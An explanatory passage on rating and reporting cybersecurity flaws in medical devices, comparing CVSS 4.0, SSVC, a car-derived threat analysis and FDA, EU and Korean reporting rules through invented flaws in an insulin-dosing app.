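The *supplemental Safety metric* is a label that a manufacturer may attach to a flaw. Its value is "Present" if the flaw could cause a major injury or worse, and "Negligible" if it could cause minor injuries at most. The manufacturer can also leave it undefined. The label informs users but never changes the score.

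Environmental metrics let an organisation adjust a published rating to its own circumstances. Two of these metrics, which cover integrity and availability in subsequent systems, have a value called "Safety" (MSI:S for integrity, MSA:S for availability) that ranks above "High" and can change the score. An organisation should choose this value if the loss of integrity or availability could seriously injure someone. Confidentiality has no equivalent value, which fits the FDA's decision to exclude data loss from patient harm.

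The base score that a manufacturer publishes does not include the Safety values. Two flaws can have the same base score even if one could kill a patient and the other could only corrupt a billing record. A hospital can account for this difference by filling in the environmental metrics, if it has staff with the time.

Patients use the insulin adviser at home and can't be expected to edit a CVSS vector, so its manufacturer would have to supply the environmental values for normal home use along with the base score. The manufacturer would also have to state its assumptions, for example that patients inject the recommended dose without checking the meter's screen.

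### SSVC

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University introduced SSVC in 2019 as an alternative to a single severity score. It has separate decision tables for different groups, including the suppliers who write patches and the organisations that install them. A supplier such as the insulin adviser's manufacturer answers four questions:

1. Is anyone exploiting the flaw? The options are no known exploitation, a public demonstration and active attacks.
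2. How useful is the flaw to an attacker? This depends on whether the attacker can automate the attack and how much each success would yield.
3. Does the flaw give the attacker partial or total control of the vulnerable component?
4. Could the attack injure the public?

The answers lead to one of four decisions. The supplier may *defer* work on the flaw, fix it in a *scheduled* update, release an *out-of-cycle* fix sooner than usual, or act *immediately* with all available resources. Organisations that install patches use the same four decisions but answer somewhat different questions, such as how exposed their own systems are.

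Version 2 of the SSVC safety scale has four levels: negligible, marginal, critical and catastrophic. The supplier's table reduces these to two, with "minimal" for negligible and "significant" for the other three. The physical injuries at each level follow IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic systems, which CVSS 4.0 also uses. Some of the level names have different meanings in the FDA's scale. The table shows the approximate correspondence between the scales.

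| Worst plausible injury | FDA severity | SSVC safety level | Supplemental Safety in CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injuries at most | Negligible or minor | Negligible | Negligible |
| Major injury | Serious or critical | Marginal | Present |
| One death | Catastrophic | Critical | Present |
| Several deaths | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | Present |

On the FDA's scale, "critical" means an injury that a patient may survive, but on SSVC's scale it means a death. A company that copies the word from one assessment to the other will therefore misstate the severity of the harm.

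The boundary between the first two rows is also uncertain. If a paramedic has to raise a patient's glucose, her injury is "serious" on the FDA's scale because she needed professional treatment. But she may feel well an hour later, and an assessor could reasonably judge that the injury was not major. That judgment would change the SSVC level from marginal to negligible and the CVSS label from Present to Negligible.

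SSVC also defines safety more broadly than the FDA defines patient harm. Its levels include psychological, financial and environmental damage. A very large leak of medical records could therefore receive a higher safety level for the distress it caused, even if nobody was physically injured.

### A threat analysis borrowed from cars

The FDA's procedure, CVSS and SSVC generally start from a known flaw, whereas the method in *Threat Assessment and Risk Analysis (TARA) for Interoperable Medical Devices* (Puder, Henle and Sax, 2023) starts from a device's design. Puder, Henle and Sax adapted it from HEAVENS 2.0, a method from the car industry, and tried it on a motorised operating table that shares its position with other equipment.

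Cars and operating theatres have similar electronics but different surroundings. A car meets unknown vehicles on open roads, while hospital staff test new equipment before they use it in surgery. Puder and colleagues therefore added a preliminary step and adjusted some of the others:

1. The team collects known threats to similar equipment in the same setting. For operating theatres, these included ransomware, tampering with sterilisers and interference with the alarms on patient monitors.
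2. It defines the device's boundaries and draws how data moves through it.
3. It checks each part of the drawing for six kinds of threat, including false identities, altered data, leaks and denial of service.
4. It describes the resulting damage and traces the paths by which an attacker could cause it.
5. It rates how feasible each path is. It also rates the impact in four categories: safety, privacy, operations and finance.
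6. It combines feasibility and impact into a risk value from 1 to 5, then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share, transfer or accept the risk.

In their example, the table reports a false height to an X-ray machine that moves around the patient. The machine could then collide with the table or the patient. The researchers found eight paths to this outcome and rated each with the formula:

F = (w_x·a_x + w_k·a_k + w_w·a_w + w_e·a_e) / (3 · (w_x + w_k + w_w + w_e))

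- F is the feasibility of the attack, from 0% to 100%.
- a_x, a_k, a_w and a_e are ratings for the expertise, knowledge of the device, window of opportunity and equipment that the attack requires. Each runs from 0, which is hardest for the attacker, to 3, which is easiest.
- w_x, w_k, w_w and w_e are the weights of the four ratings. Puder and colleagues set them all to 1.
- The 3 in the denominator makes the highest possible result 100%.

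One path required the attacker to enter the operating theatre, open the table and connect to its internal wiring. Its ratings of 2, 1, 0 and 2 added up to 5 out of 12, or 42%, which the researchers classed as low feasibility. Two other paths scored 83%, which they classed as high. They gave each threat the rating of its easiest path, which makes sense because an attacker can choose that path.

Because the formula averages the ratings, it can hide an obstacle that would stop the attack. For example, if an attacker has almost no opportunity (0) but needs no special expertise, knowledge or equipment (3 each), feasibility is 9/12, or 75%, which Puder and colleagues class as medium. A team should override the formula if one low rating makes the attack path impractical.

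All three threats in the example received the highest risk value, 5, although one had medium feasibility and the other two had high. The method identified several ways an attacker could injure the patient, but the identical risk values gave little help in choosing which to block first.

The last step in the paper links these risk values to the software safety classes of IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical device software. Class A is for software that can't contribute to an unacceptable risk of injury, class B for software that could cause a non-serious injury, and class C for software that could cause serious injury or death. Puder and colleagues suggest treating values of 1 or 2 as class A, 3 or 4 as class B, and 5 as class C.

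This link is convenient but doubtful, because classes B and C differ in how badly the software could injure someone, while the risk value also depends on how easily an attacker could succeed. A fatal but difficult attack might receive a 4 and be placed in class B, which is for non-serious injuries. Combining the four impact categories into one rating can create the opposite problem, since a costly leak could receive a 5 without endangering anyone. A manufacturer that wants a safety class should therefore base it on the safety rating alone and use the combined value to decide what to fix first.

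The method's main advantage for machine-learning devices is that the team can use it before anyone reports a flaw. The team can include the training data and the retraining server in its diagram and ask who could alter them. Like STPA-Sec, the method depends on a complete diagram, but it also rates how feasible each attack is.

### Five flaws in the insulin adviser

It is easier to see how the methods differ when they are all applied to the same flaws. The five flaws used here are invented and concern the version of the insulin adviser in which the patient injects the dose herself.

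- **Leaked glucose records.** A wrong database setting lets anyone on the internet read patients' histories but not change them.
- **Membership inference.** A user can confirm that a particular person's data was in the training set.
- **Outage with manual fallback.** An attacker can easily take the cloud server offline for a day. Every patient has a written dosing plan and knows how to use it.
- **Falsified readings.** Someone near the patient can change the readings that the meter sends to the phone. The attack needs some skill, and the team rates exploitability as medium.
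- **Poisoned retraining data.** An attacker creates false accounts whose data makes the next version of the model recommend too much insulin for very young children. The attacker needs many accounts and has to avoid the manufacturer's checks, so the team rates exploitability as low.

The FDA column below uses the invented matrix. The SSVC column gives only the safety level, because the final decision also depends on facts that can change from day to day. For example, the falsified-readings flaw could become more urgent if someone published a tool for exploiting it. The table omits CVSS scores because the short descriptions leave too many metrics undetermined.

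| Flaw | TIR57 sort | FDA matrix | SSVC safety level | CVSS 4.0 safety values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked glucose records | Security risk only | Controlled | Negligible | Supplemental: Negligible. Environmental: none |
| Membership inference | Security risk only | Controlled | Negligible | Supplemental: Negligible. Environmental: none |
| Outage with manual fallback | Security risk only | Controlled | Negligible | Supplemental: Negligible. Environmental: none |
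| Falsified readings | Security and safety risk | Uncontrolled | Critical | Supplemental: Present. Environmental: MSI:S |
| Poisoned retraining data | Security and safety risk | Uncontrolled | Catastrophic | Supplemental: Present. Environmental: MSI:S |

The methods largely agree on which flaws could injure a patient, but differ more on how much each flaw matters and what would change its class.

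**Leaked records.** The result matches an FDA example in which a wrong database setting exposes patient information on a chemistry analyser. Although a researcher had published code for exploiting the flaw, the FDA classed the risk as controlled because unauthorised users could view the data but not edit it. The leak would still count as a harm under TIR57's wider definition. It might receive a higher level under SSVC if it caused widespread distress.

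CVSS could produce the most misleading ranking. Anyone on the internet can exploit the records leak without a password, while an attacker must be near the patient to falsify readings. The leak could therefore easily get the higher base score, and a manufacturer that fixed flaws strictly in order of score would fix it before the flaw that could cause an overdose.

All the safety methods give membership inference the same class as the leaked records, although the leak reveals a person's whole glucose history and membership inference reveals only that she was in the training set. This difference can appear in CVSS's confidentiality values but not in a safety class, so the manufacturer needs a separate privacy assessment to decide which flaw to fix first.

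The usual fix, adding noise during training, also needs a safety review because it could introduce a small error into every patient's insulin dose to correct a flaw that injures no one.

The methods in the table agree about an outage only because patients can fall back on their written plans. If 2% of the 10,000 patients had lost their plans, an outage would leave 200 people guessing their doses, and some of them might need hospital treatment. The severity would rise to at least serious, which makes the risk uncontrolled at high exploitability. Under TIR57 it would then count as a safety risk, its SSVC safety impact would rise to marginal or higher, and the CVSS environmental value would become MSA:S. The CVSS base score would stay the same because nothing about the server had changed.

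The manufacturer therefore can't assign this class from the software alone. It has to find out how many patients could manage without the app, perhaps by asking a sample of them to work out a dose from their plans.

Under every method, the flaw that allows falsified readings counts as a danger to the patient if the assessor considers the whole system. The meter's manufacturer, which doesn't know how every app uses the readings, could leave the supplemental Safety metric undefined or set it to Negligible. The insulin adviser's manufacturer should therefore not copy the meter's rating.

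The result for poisoned retraining data is the least stable in the table because the harm depends on how sensitive the patient is to insulin. Suppose the altered model adds half a unit to every dose. If one unit lowers an adult's glucose by about 50 milligrams per decilitre, the extra insulin lowers it by 25, which may do little harm. A very young child needs much less insulin, so one unit might lower the child's glucose by 150. The extra half unit would then lower it by 75, and a child who should have ended up at 110 would fall to 35, which is dangerously low. Several children could die before anyone connected the cases.

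An assessor who looked at the average patient would underrate this flaw under any of the methods. The FDA matrix has a further problem, because it classes the risk as uncontrolled only because the team rated the severity as catastrophic. If the team decided that a life-threatening injury was the worst realistic outcome, it would choose "critical", and the flaw would move to the controlled class. The TIR57 sort and the CVSS safety values would stay the same, because a life-threatening injury is enough to give the same result in both.

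The low exploitability rating is a weak reason to accept this risk, because the manufacturer based it on a guess about how well its checks would detect false accounts. It could test that guess by having its staff try to poison a copy of the model. Until it does, it would be safer to treat exploitability as at least medium, which makes the risk uncontrolled under either severity rating.

### How far assessors agree

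A method is of limited use if two competent teams reach different answers with it. For medical devices, the best available evidence on this kind of agreement concerns CVSS 3.0 and is in the FDA's summary on the MITRE rubric.

The summary compares ratings of the same medical-device flaws by two American government bodies. One is the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), and the other is ICS-CERT, a federal team that issued security advisories. Neither set of ratings used the rubric. The two bodies chose identical vectors for about 37% of the flaws. They differed on one metric for about 26% and on two or more for about 40%. (The rounded figures add up to slightly more than 100%.)

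| CVSS 3.0 metric | Agreement |
|---|---|
| User interaction | 95% |
| Scope | 91% |
| Attack vector | 82% |
| Privileges required | 80% |
| Attack complexity | 76% |
| Availability impact | 74% |
| Integrity impact | 72% |
| Confidentiality impact | 66% |

The assessors agreed least about what an attack would do to data and functions, which is the information a safety team needs most. They disagreed about the effect on integrity for more than a quarter of the flaws. If one assessor thinks a flaw lets an attacker change glucose readings and another thinks it only lets the attacker see them, they will probably put the flaw in different safety classes.

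MITRE then tested the rubric with four manufacturers, whose products included infusion pumps, imaging equipment, heart implants and dialysis machines. In one part of the trial, manufacturers used the rubric to rescore six vulnerabilities in their own products. The severity rating changed for three. Two fell, mostly because the teams judged scope differently. The third rose from medium (5.3) to high (8.0). The original team had concentrated on an outside researcher's claims, and the rubric's questions led it to consider effects that only the manufacturer knew about.

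In another part, two teams from the same company independently rated the same three flaws. The teams reached the same severity ranking each time, and the FDA reports that their vectors differed by only one metric. (The vectors printed for the third flaw are identical but have different scores, so one of them is presumably a misprint.) The FDA considered this consistency good compared with that of the two government bodies.

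Three flaws are too few to show an improvement. Without the rubric, the government bodies differed on at most one metric for about 63% of flaws. At that rate, two teams would agree that closely on all three flaws about a quarter of the time (0.63³ = 0.25). The comparison also favours the rubric, because colleagues who know the same product should agree more often than two outside organisations.

The participants said that the rubric made their discussions more systematic and helped them settle disagreements, although it was more complicated than CVSS alone. They also thought their new ratings were more accurate, but the trial had no independent measure of accuracy. The FDA described the data as relatively "thin".

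The trials' reported comparisons cover vectors, scores and severity rankings. They do not show whether two teams would agree that a flaw is safety-relevant or that its risk is uncontrolled, which is the decision that matters most for patients. None of the reported results involves an attack on a machine-learning model. Agreement on such attacks could well be lower because fewer people have experience rating them.

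A manufacturer could run a small test of whether its assessors agree by having two teams independently classify the same ten flaws. The disagreements would show which questions need clearer instructions. In the meantime, publishing the reasons for a class, as the FDA recommends with CVSS vectors, at least lets outsiders see where an assessor might have gone wrong.

### Flaws with no catalogue entry or patch

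Much of security practice assumes that a flaw has an entry in a public catalogue such as CVE and that someone will eventually patch it. Many flaws in machine-learning devices fit this pattern. Chase and colleagues note that these devices run on ordinary software and can contain ordinary coding errors. For example, a bug in the library that opens scan files can have a catalogue entry, a score and a patch.

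A trained model can have a weakness even when all of its code is correct. For example, a cancer detector may misread a slightly altered scan, while another product built with the same code but different training data may not. Such a weakness may never receive an entry in CVE, the catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A hospital that checks its equipment for known flaws would then miss it, as would a tool such as SAMD, which starts its search from CVE.

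A vulnerability's safety class should not depend on whether it is listed in a catalogue. The FDA's 2016 guidance defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, procedure or human behaviour that a threat could exploit, and doesn't require a catalogue entry. A manufacturer can also apply the FDA matrix, CVSS or SSVC to a flaw that only its own engineers know about, although it will have no outside rating to compare with its own.

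Some CVSS metrics are hard to apply to a model. In the poisoning example, the attacker corrupts the training data months before the altered doses reach patients. The retraining server is the vulnerable system and the app is a subsequent system, but an assessor who examines only the released app may find nothing wrong with it. The effect on integrity is also hard to rate as low or high, because the model gives nearly everyone the correct dose but the few wrong doses could be fatal. The assessor should base the safety class on the patients who receive the wrong doses.

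Chase and colleagues warn that engineers also can't be completely confident that a patch will always work, because a model's errors are hard to trace. For example, retraining the cancer detector on altered scans might stop most attacks but not all.

CVSS 3.0 has a metric for how far a flaw has been repaired. Its values include an official fix, a temporary fix, a workaround and no available remedy. A partly successful retraining could plausibly count as any of the first three. The FDA matrix suits this case better because it is based on the risk that remains. The manufacturer can count the retraining as one safeguard and add another that does not depend on the model, such as accepting only scans that carry the hospital scanner's digital signature.

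Retraining can even bring a flaw back. If false accounts have poisoned the insulin adviser's data, a new version trained on the same data will probably make the same mistakes. The manufacturer has to find and remove the false records before retraining. Until then, it could return to the last version trained before the attack, if it has kept that version and can work out when the poisoning began.

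## What regulators require for each class

The class a manufacturer assigns to a flaw in a device already on sale largely determines how fast the manufacturer must act and whom it must tell. In the United States, the main boundary is between controlled and uncontrolled risk, which the manufacturer decides by weighing exploitability against the severity of patient harm. European and Korean reporting duties depend more on events, such as a serious incident or an intrusion, than on the class.

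### American rules now in force

American manufacturers have to follow section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which covers patching, and two sets of federal device regulations. Part 803 requires reports of injuries and certain malfunctions, and Part 806 requires reports of certain corrections and removals. The FDA's 2016 guidance explains how the agency applies Part 806 to security flaws. The guidance is not binding, and "should" in it means only that the FDA recommends something.

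The FDA still publishes the guidance, which is almost ten years old, but now notes at the front that it predates the Quality Management System Regulation. That regulation took effect on 2 February 2026 and adopts ISO 13485, the international quality standard for device makers, so some of the guidance's references to the older quality rules are out of date. The reporting duties are in separate regulations, which this change did not replace.

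Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) lists five FDA documents on device cybersecurity, from 2014, 2016, 2023, 2025 and 2026. Only the 2016 document deals mainly with devices already in use, so manufacturers still rely on it to determine their duties for each class.

### Controlled risk

Manufacturers have few legal duties when a risk is controlled. The FDA calls the fix a "cybersecurity routine update or patch" and treats it as an improvement to the device. The manufacturer generally doesn't have to report it under Part 806, and the FDA typically doesn't review the software change before release. This holds even if the manufacturer releases the patch ahead of schedule or sends it to many devices. The insulin adviser's manufacturer could therefore correct the database setting that exposed glucose records without telling the FDA, although privacy law might require it to notify others.

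High-risk devices that needed full premarket approval are an exception, because their manufacturers must describe such changes in a periodic report, usually annual. In one FDA example, malware on such a device's computer collects internet browsing information but doesn't affect safety or essential performance. The manufacturer includes the update in its annual report and does not report it as a correction. Few AI devices fall under this exception, since nearly all reached the market through the 510(k) pathway.

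The FDA encourages manufacturers to keep reducing controlled risks and to tell users about those that remain. But the controlled class includes dangerous flaws that are hard to exploit, so the FDA may not hear about a flaw that could kill a patient. The FDA relies on the manufacturer to notice if a new tool makes the flaw easy to exploit, and the risk therefore uncontrolled.

A fix to a model may also be harder to treat as routine, because the FDA requires a new 510(k) application for significant changes to a device's design. Retraining the cancer detector to resist altered scans could change its sensitivity for every patient, so the manufacturer might need a new application unless an approved change control plan covers the retraining.

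### Uncontrolled risk and the two deadlines

If the risk is uncontrolled, the manufacturer should reduce it to an acceptable level as quickly as possible. It must also report the vulnerability under Part 806, unless it has already reported it under another rule such as Part 803. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the Part 806 duty if the manufacturer meets four conditions:

1. Nobody knows of a death or serious adverse event associated with the vulnerability.
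2. Within 30 days of learning of the vulnerability, the manufacturer tells its customers, identifies temporary protections and develops a plan to make the risk acceptable.
3. Within 60 days, it fixes the vulnerability, confirms that the fix works and distributes it.
4. It actively participates in an information sharing and analysis organisation (ISAO), a group whose members exchange warnings about threats, and gives the ISAO whatever it has told customers.

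The 30-day message must describe the flaw and its likely effect, any temporary protections, and what the company is doing about it. Both deadlines are maximums, since the FDA wants each step completed "as soon as possible".

Two of the FDA's examples show why the fourth condition matters. The manufacturer of the device with the unprotected communication port meets both deadlines and belongs to an ISAO, so it needn't file a Part 806 report. The maker of the implanted heart device with the fixed password distributes an emergency patch within 60 days but must report because it doesn't participate in an ISAO. The FDA is in effect offering manufacturers less paperwork in exchange for warning one another. This exchange is reasonable because other companies may have the same flaw. However, a count of Part 806 reports will omit flaws handled this way.

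Suppose the insulin adviser's manufacturer learns that someone near a patient can falsify the meter's readings. By day 30, the manufacturer could tell patients to compare the number on the phone with the meter's screen before every injection. By day 60, it would want the app to accept only digitally signed readings, but the meter's manufacturer would have to add the signature. If that company is slow, the app could stop accepting readings from the meter and ask patients to type them in. The FDA accepts a permanent workaround like this if the remaining risk is acceptable and the workaround adds no more risk than the original flaw posed. Patients may mistype readings, such as entering 210 for 110, so the safety team would have to estimate how often this happens.

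Fixing a model trained on poisoned data could take longer than 60 days, partly because the manufacturer has to test the retrained model on data from enough young children to show that their doses are right. Returning to an earlier, clean version may be the only way to meet the deadline.

It is also unclear when the 60 days begin for a weakness in a model. A published attack on a similar model is a cybersecurity signal, the FDA's term for any information that points to a possible or confirmed vulnerability. The manufacturer should investigate it, but the guidance does not specify whether a manufacturer has "learned of" a flaw in its own model before testing the model for it. A manufacturer could postpone the deadline by delaying the test, so its procedures should also set a time limit for testing.

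If a manufacturer leaves an uncontrolled risk in place, the FDA may conclude that the device has a reasonable probability of causing serious injury or death, and take enforcement action.

### Patching duties under section 524B

Congress added section 524B in 2022. According to 24x7's *FDA Finalizes Medical Device Cybersecurity Premarket Guidance*, the section covers "cyber devices", which generally contain software, connect to the internet and have features that attackers could exploit. The insulin adviser qualifies as one.

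According to 24x7's *FDA Updates Medical Device Cybersecurity Guidance*, a manufacturer applying to the FDA must submit a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after release. The plan must include a procedure for coordinated disclosure, in which outside researchers report flaws privately so that the company can prepare a fix. The manufacturer must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security and supply a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software in the device.

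The statute requires manufacturers to fix known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle that they can justify. They must fix critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible, outside that cycle. The 2016 guidance also uses the term "uncontrolled risk", so a manufacturer's own classification now affects what the law requires of it. The statute has no 60-day allowance, so a manufacturer that could release a simple fix in a week might violate it by waiting until day 59.

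The first duty in section 524B isn't expressly limited to patient harm. A flaw that exposes every patient's glucose history could arguably be "unacceptable" under the statute even if its risk of patient harm is controlled. If so, the statute sets a patching deadline for some flaws that affect only data, and the 2016 guidance does not.

The section's requirements apply to applications submitted to the FDA since 29 March 2023. A device authorised before then must meet them only when its manufacturer files a new application. FDA's *Select Updates for the Premarket Cybersecurity Guidance* (2024) was a draft on how to comply, and the current advice is in the premarket guidance of February 2026.

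A software bill of materials makes it much easier to find every device that contains a vulnerable library, but it does not have to identify the data used to train the model or the public model the developers started from. A manufacturer should record both, because a poisoned dataset could affect several of its products.

### What triggers a report

Under Part 803, an American manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage (Jung and Son). The FDA's severity scale uses "serious" more broadly, to include any injury that needs professional treatment.

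The FDA requires some reports even when no patient has been harmed. Part 803 covers patient harm, but also a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, as one of the FDA's examples reflects. Part 806 can require a report of an uncontrolled vulnerability that nobody has exploited. Jung and Son therefore understate the American duties when they conclude that security incidents reach the FDA's mandatory channels only when they appear as patient harm. They are right that the United States has no general duty to report every cyberattack on a medical device.

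The malfunction rule is hard to apply to a model given manipulated input. A malfunction is a failure to meet specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If an attacker changes a glucose reading from 110 to 260, the insulin adviser calculates the correct dose for 260, and a manufacturer that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The better reading is that a device intended to recommend safe doses has failed when it recommends an overdose.

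EU device law, as Jung and Son quote it, requires reports of any "serious incident" that "directly or indirectly led, might have led, or might lead to" death, a serious decline in someone's health or a serious public health threat. The decline may be temporary and may affect a patient, user or bystander. Purely digital incidents usually fall outside these reporting rules. Some come under the NIS2 Directive, which covers the security of important organisations such as large hospitals, and others under data protection law.

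Korea has the widest reporting duty of the three. In addition to serious adverse events, manufacturers must report electronic intrusions to the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety, healthcare providers and users, even if nobody is hurt. Jung and Son describe an intrusion as any act that affects a digital device's safety, efficacy or performance by means such as hacking, viruses, denial of service or electromagnetic interference. Because this definition requires an act, it apparently does not cover a flaw that only a good-faith researcher has found. An April 2025 notice also requires manufacturers to document their security work, including measures specific to AI.

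The table shows how the three systems would probably treat four events involving the insulin adviser.

| Event | United States | European Union | Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| A falsified reading leads to a life-threatening overdose | Report of serious injury | Report of serious incident | Reports of intrusion and serious adverse event |
| The patient notices the false reading and does not inject | Report if it counts as a malfunction likely to cause serious injury next time | Probably reportable, because it might have led to serious harm | Report of intrusion |
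| A researcher finds the flaw, and nobody has exploited it | Report of correction if the risk is uncontrolled, unless the manufacturer meets the four conditions | Debatable as an incident, but safety corrections in the field are reportable | Apparently no intrusion to report |
| A thief copies glucose records and changes nothing | No device report | Data protection law, not device reporting | Doubtful, unless performance or safety suffers |

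A company that sells in all three markets may therefore have to report the second event in Korea before it has decided whether the event counts as a "malfunction" in the United States. The company would be wise to keep one internal record of all four events so that it does not have to reconstruct the facts for each regulator.

### Action before a confirmed injury

Regulators have acted on several security flaws before anyone confirmed an injury. The cases below involve equipment or software that a machine-learning model could depend on, though none was an attack on such a model.

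The warning most similar to the insulin adviser's case is the 2019 one about Medtronic's MiniMed insulin pumps. Someone nearby could change the pumps' settings. Even a perfectly robust dosing model would not protect a patient from an attacker who controls the pump directly, so a manufacturer that connects its model to a pump must also assess the pump's flaws.

URGENT/11, also from 2019, was a set of flaws in IPnet, a component that other companies had built into several operating systems. AHA's *FDA alerts providers, others to medical device cyber vulnerability* reports that a remote attacker could have taken control of a device or stopped it from working. The FDA issued recommendations to manufacturers, healthcare providers and patients before it had received any reports of adverse events. A machine-learning device could have had these flaws without its maker knowing, since the component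 came from a supplier's supplier. The bill of materials that section 524B now requires should make such flaws easier to trace.

The recall of IntelePACS, Intelerad software that hospitals use to store and view scans, matters more for imaging models. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk*, reported in November that an attacker could take over an administrator's session, change or delete study data, and lock out legitimate users. Intelerad told hospitals to restrict access while it developed patches. Yesil's brief account mentions no injuries.

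If a cancer detector takes its scans from such an archive, the recall also concerns the detector's manufacturer, because an attacker who can change stored scans can change the model's input. The manufacturer may have put model stealing in the data-only class on the assumption that nobody could alter a scan, and it would now have to review that decision. FDA's recall notice for GE Healthcare's Centricity imaging products describes a similar danger, in which someone could discover the service login and possibly manipulate patient data.

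Yesil lists the IntelePACS recall as Class II. The FDA uses Class I for products with a reasonable probability of causing serious injury or death, and Class II where harm would be temporary or reversible, or serious harm is a remote possibility. Device classes are numbered the opposite way, with class III carrying the highest risk. In October 2025 the FDA assigned Class I to a correction for Abiomed's Automated Impella Controller, which manages a pump that supports a weakened heart. According to OR Manager, a magazine for operating-room managers, Abiomed had found flaws in the operating system that posed "unacceptable residual risk", the phrase the FDA uses to define uncontrolled risk. Hospitals could keep using the controllers, but the FDA warned that leaving uncorrected ones on a network could lead to serious injury or death.

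Equipment that supplies a model's measurements can also have vulnerabilities. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) describes a backdoor in a monitor that tracks a patient's heart rhythm, blood oxygen, blood pressure and breathing. This backdoor is a hidden way into the monitor's software, unlike the hidden trigger in a poisoned model. An outside researcher reported a vulnerability, and CISA then tested the monitor. If a hospital sends the monitor's data to a model that warns of heart failure, the model's manufacturer needs to know about the backdoor.

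Recalls can also be small and precautionary. Murphy's *GE HealthCare recalls certain CT systems due to 'security vulnerability'* describes a 2026 recall of about 200 scanners worldwide, with no reported breaches. These cases show that regulators and companies will act on a flaw alone if someone can explain how it might hurt a patient. They do not show how often attackers exploit such flaws, or whether the same system would detect a flaw in a machine-learning model.

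### How an attack on a model could escape the record

Few real-world attacks on medical models are known. This may be because such attacks are very rare, but the reporting systems would probably not identify one if it happened.

Jung and Son point out that adverse-event databases use coarse categories such as "computer software problem". A poisoned model, a programming error and a failed update could all receive that label. A falsified glucose reading would be even harder to distinguish from an ordinary bad measurement. Reports of faulty data acquisition are so common for machine-learning devices that a few deliberate falsifications would not stand out.

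An attack is also recorded as an attack only if someone notices that the output was wrong, connects it with the device, files a report and finds evidence of tampering. Suppose, using invented figures, that people notice half of all attacks, report a fifth of those they notice and correctly trace a tenth of those they report. Only 1 attack in 100 would then be recorded as an attack. If 20 attacks a year occurred at random, the record would contain one every five years on average. In a five-year period with about 100 attacks, the chance that none would be recorded is about 37%.

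The record would also be empty if there had been no attacks. The lack of reports therefore can't establish that the attack rate is zero, and it doesn't support the claim that hidden attacks are common.

Better evidence has to come from the devices. The FDA's 2016 guidance acknowledges that a medical device may be unable to detect an attack and may depend on network monitoring. It recommends features that help detect attacks and preserve evidence that investigators can trust. For a machine-learning device, that evidence should include the exact input, its source, the output and the model version. An investigator who has only the false reading of 260 and reruns the insulin adviser on it will get the same three units and may conclude that the adviser worked correctly. The meter's memory would reveal the attack if it still shows 110.

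The guidance also recommends checking whether a flaw in one product affects the company's other products. If three imaging products were built from the same pretrained model, an attack on one is a good reason to test all three.

### Reporting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have injured a patient but did not, such as a false reading that the patient noticed in time. Near misses are probably more common than injuries and can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. Reports from several companies might also expose an attack that each company would see as a single odd reading. Jung and Son favour this kind of wider monitoring, which would treat vulnerabilities and changes in performance as signals alongside injuries.

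The workload depends on how broadly regulators define a near miss. The insulin adviser's 10,000 users enter about 40,000 readings a day. If the app flagged 1 in 1,000 as suspicious, the manufacturer would have 40 cases to review each day, which would take 10 hours at 15 minutes each. Nearly all would be caused by unwashed fingers or faulty test strips. A regulator that received every such case from every manufacturer could easily overlook the few that mattered. Jung and Son expect Korea's broad duties to create a gap between the policy's aims and practice.

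Reporting can also create risks. A detailed public report of an unpatched flaw helps attackers, and a company that fears lawsuits may put less effort into finding near misses if it must disclose each one. The FDA's use of ISAOs avoids part of this problem because members can warn one another without publishing everything, but companies outside the group may learn of a flaw too late.

A narrower duty would keep most of the benefit. Manufacturers could be required to report a near miss only if they have evidence of tampering, or if a false input passed all the device's automatic checks and only a person stopped it. Their reports could stay confidential until a fix is available, and could use standard fields for the type of input, the model version and the suspected method. Ordinary measurement errors would stay in the manufacturer's own records, where an analyst could search them if a pattern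 emerged later.
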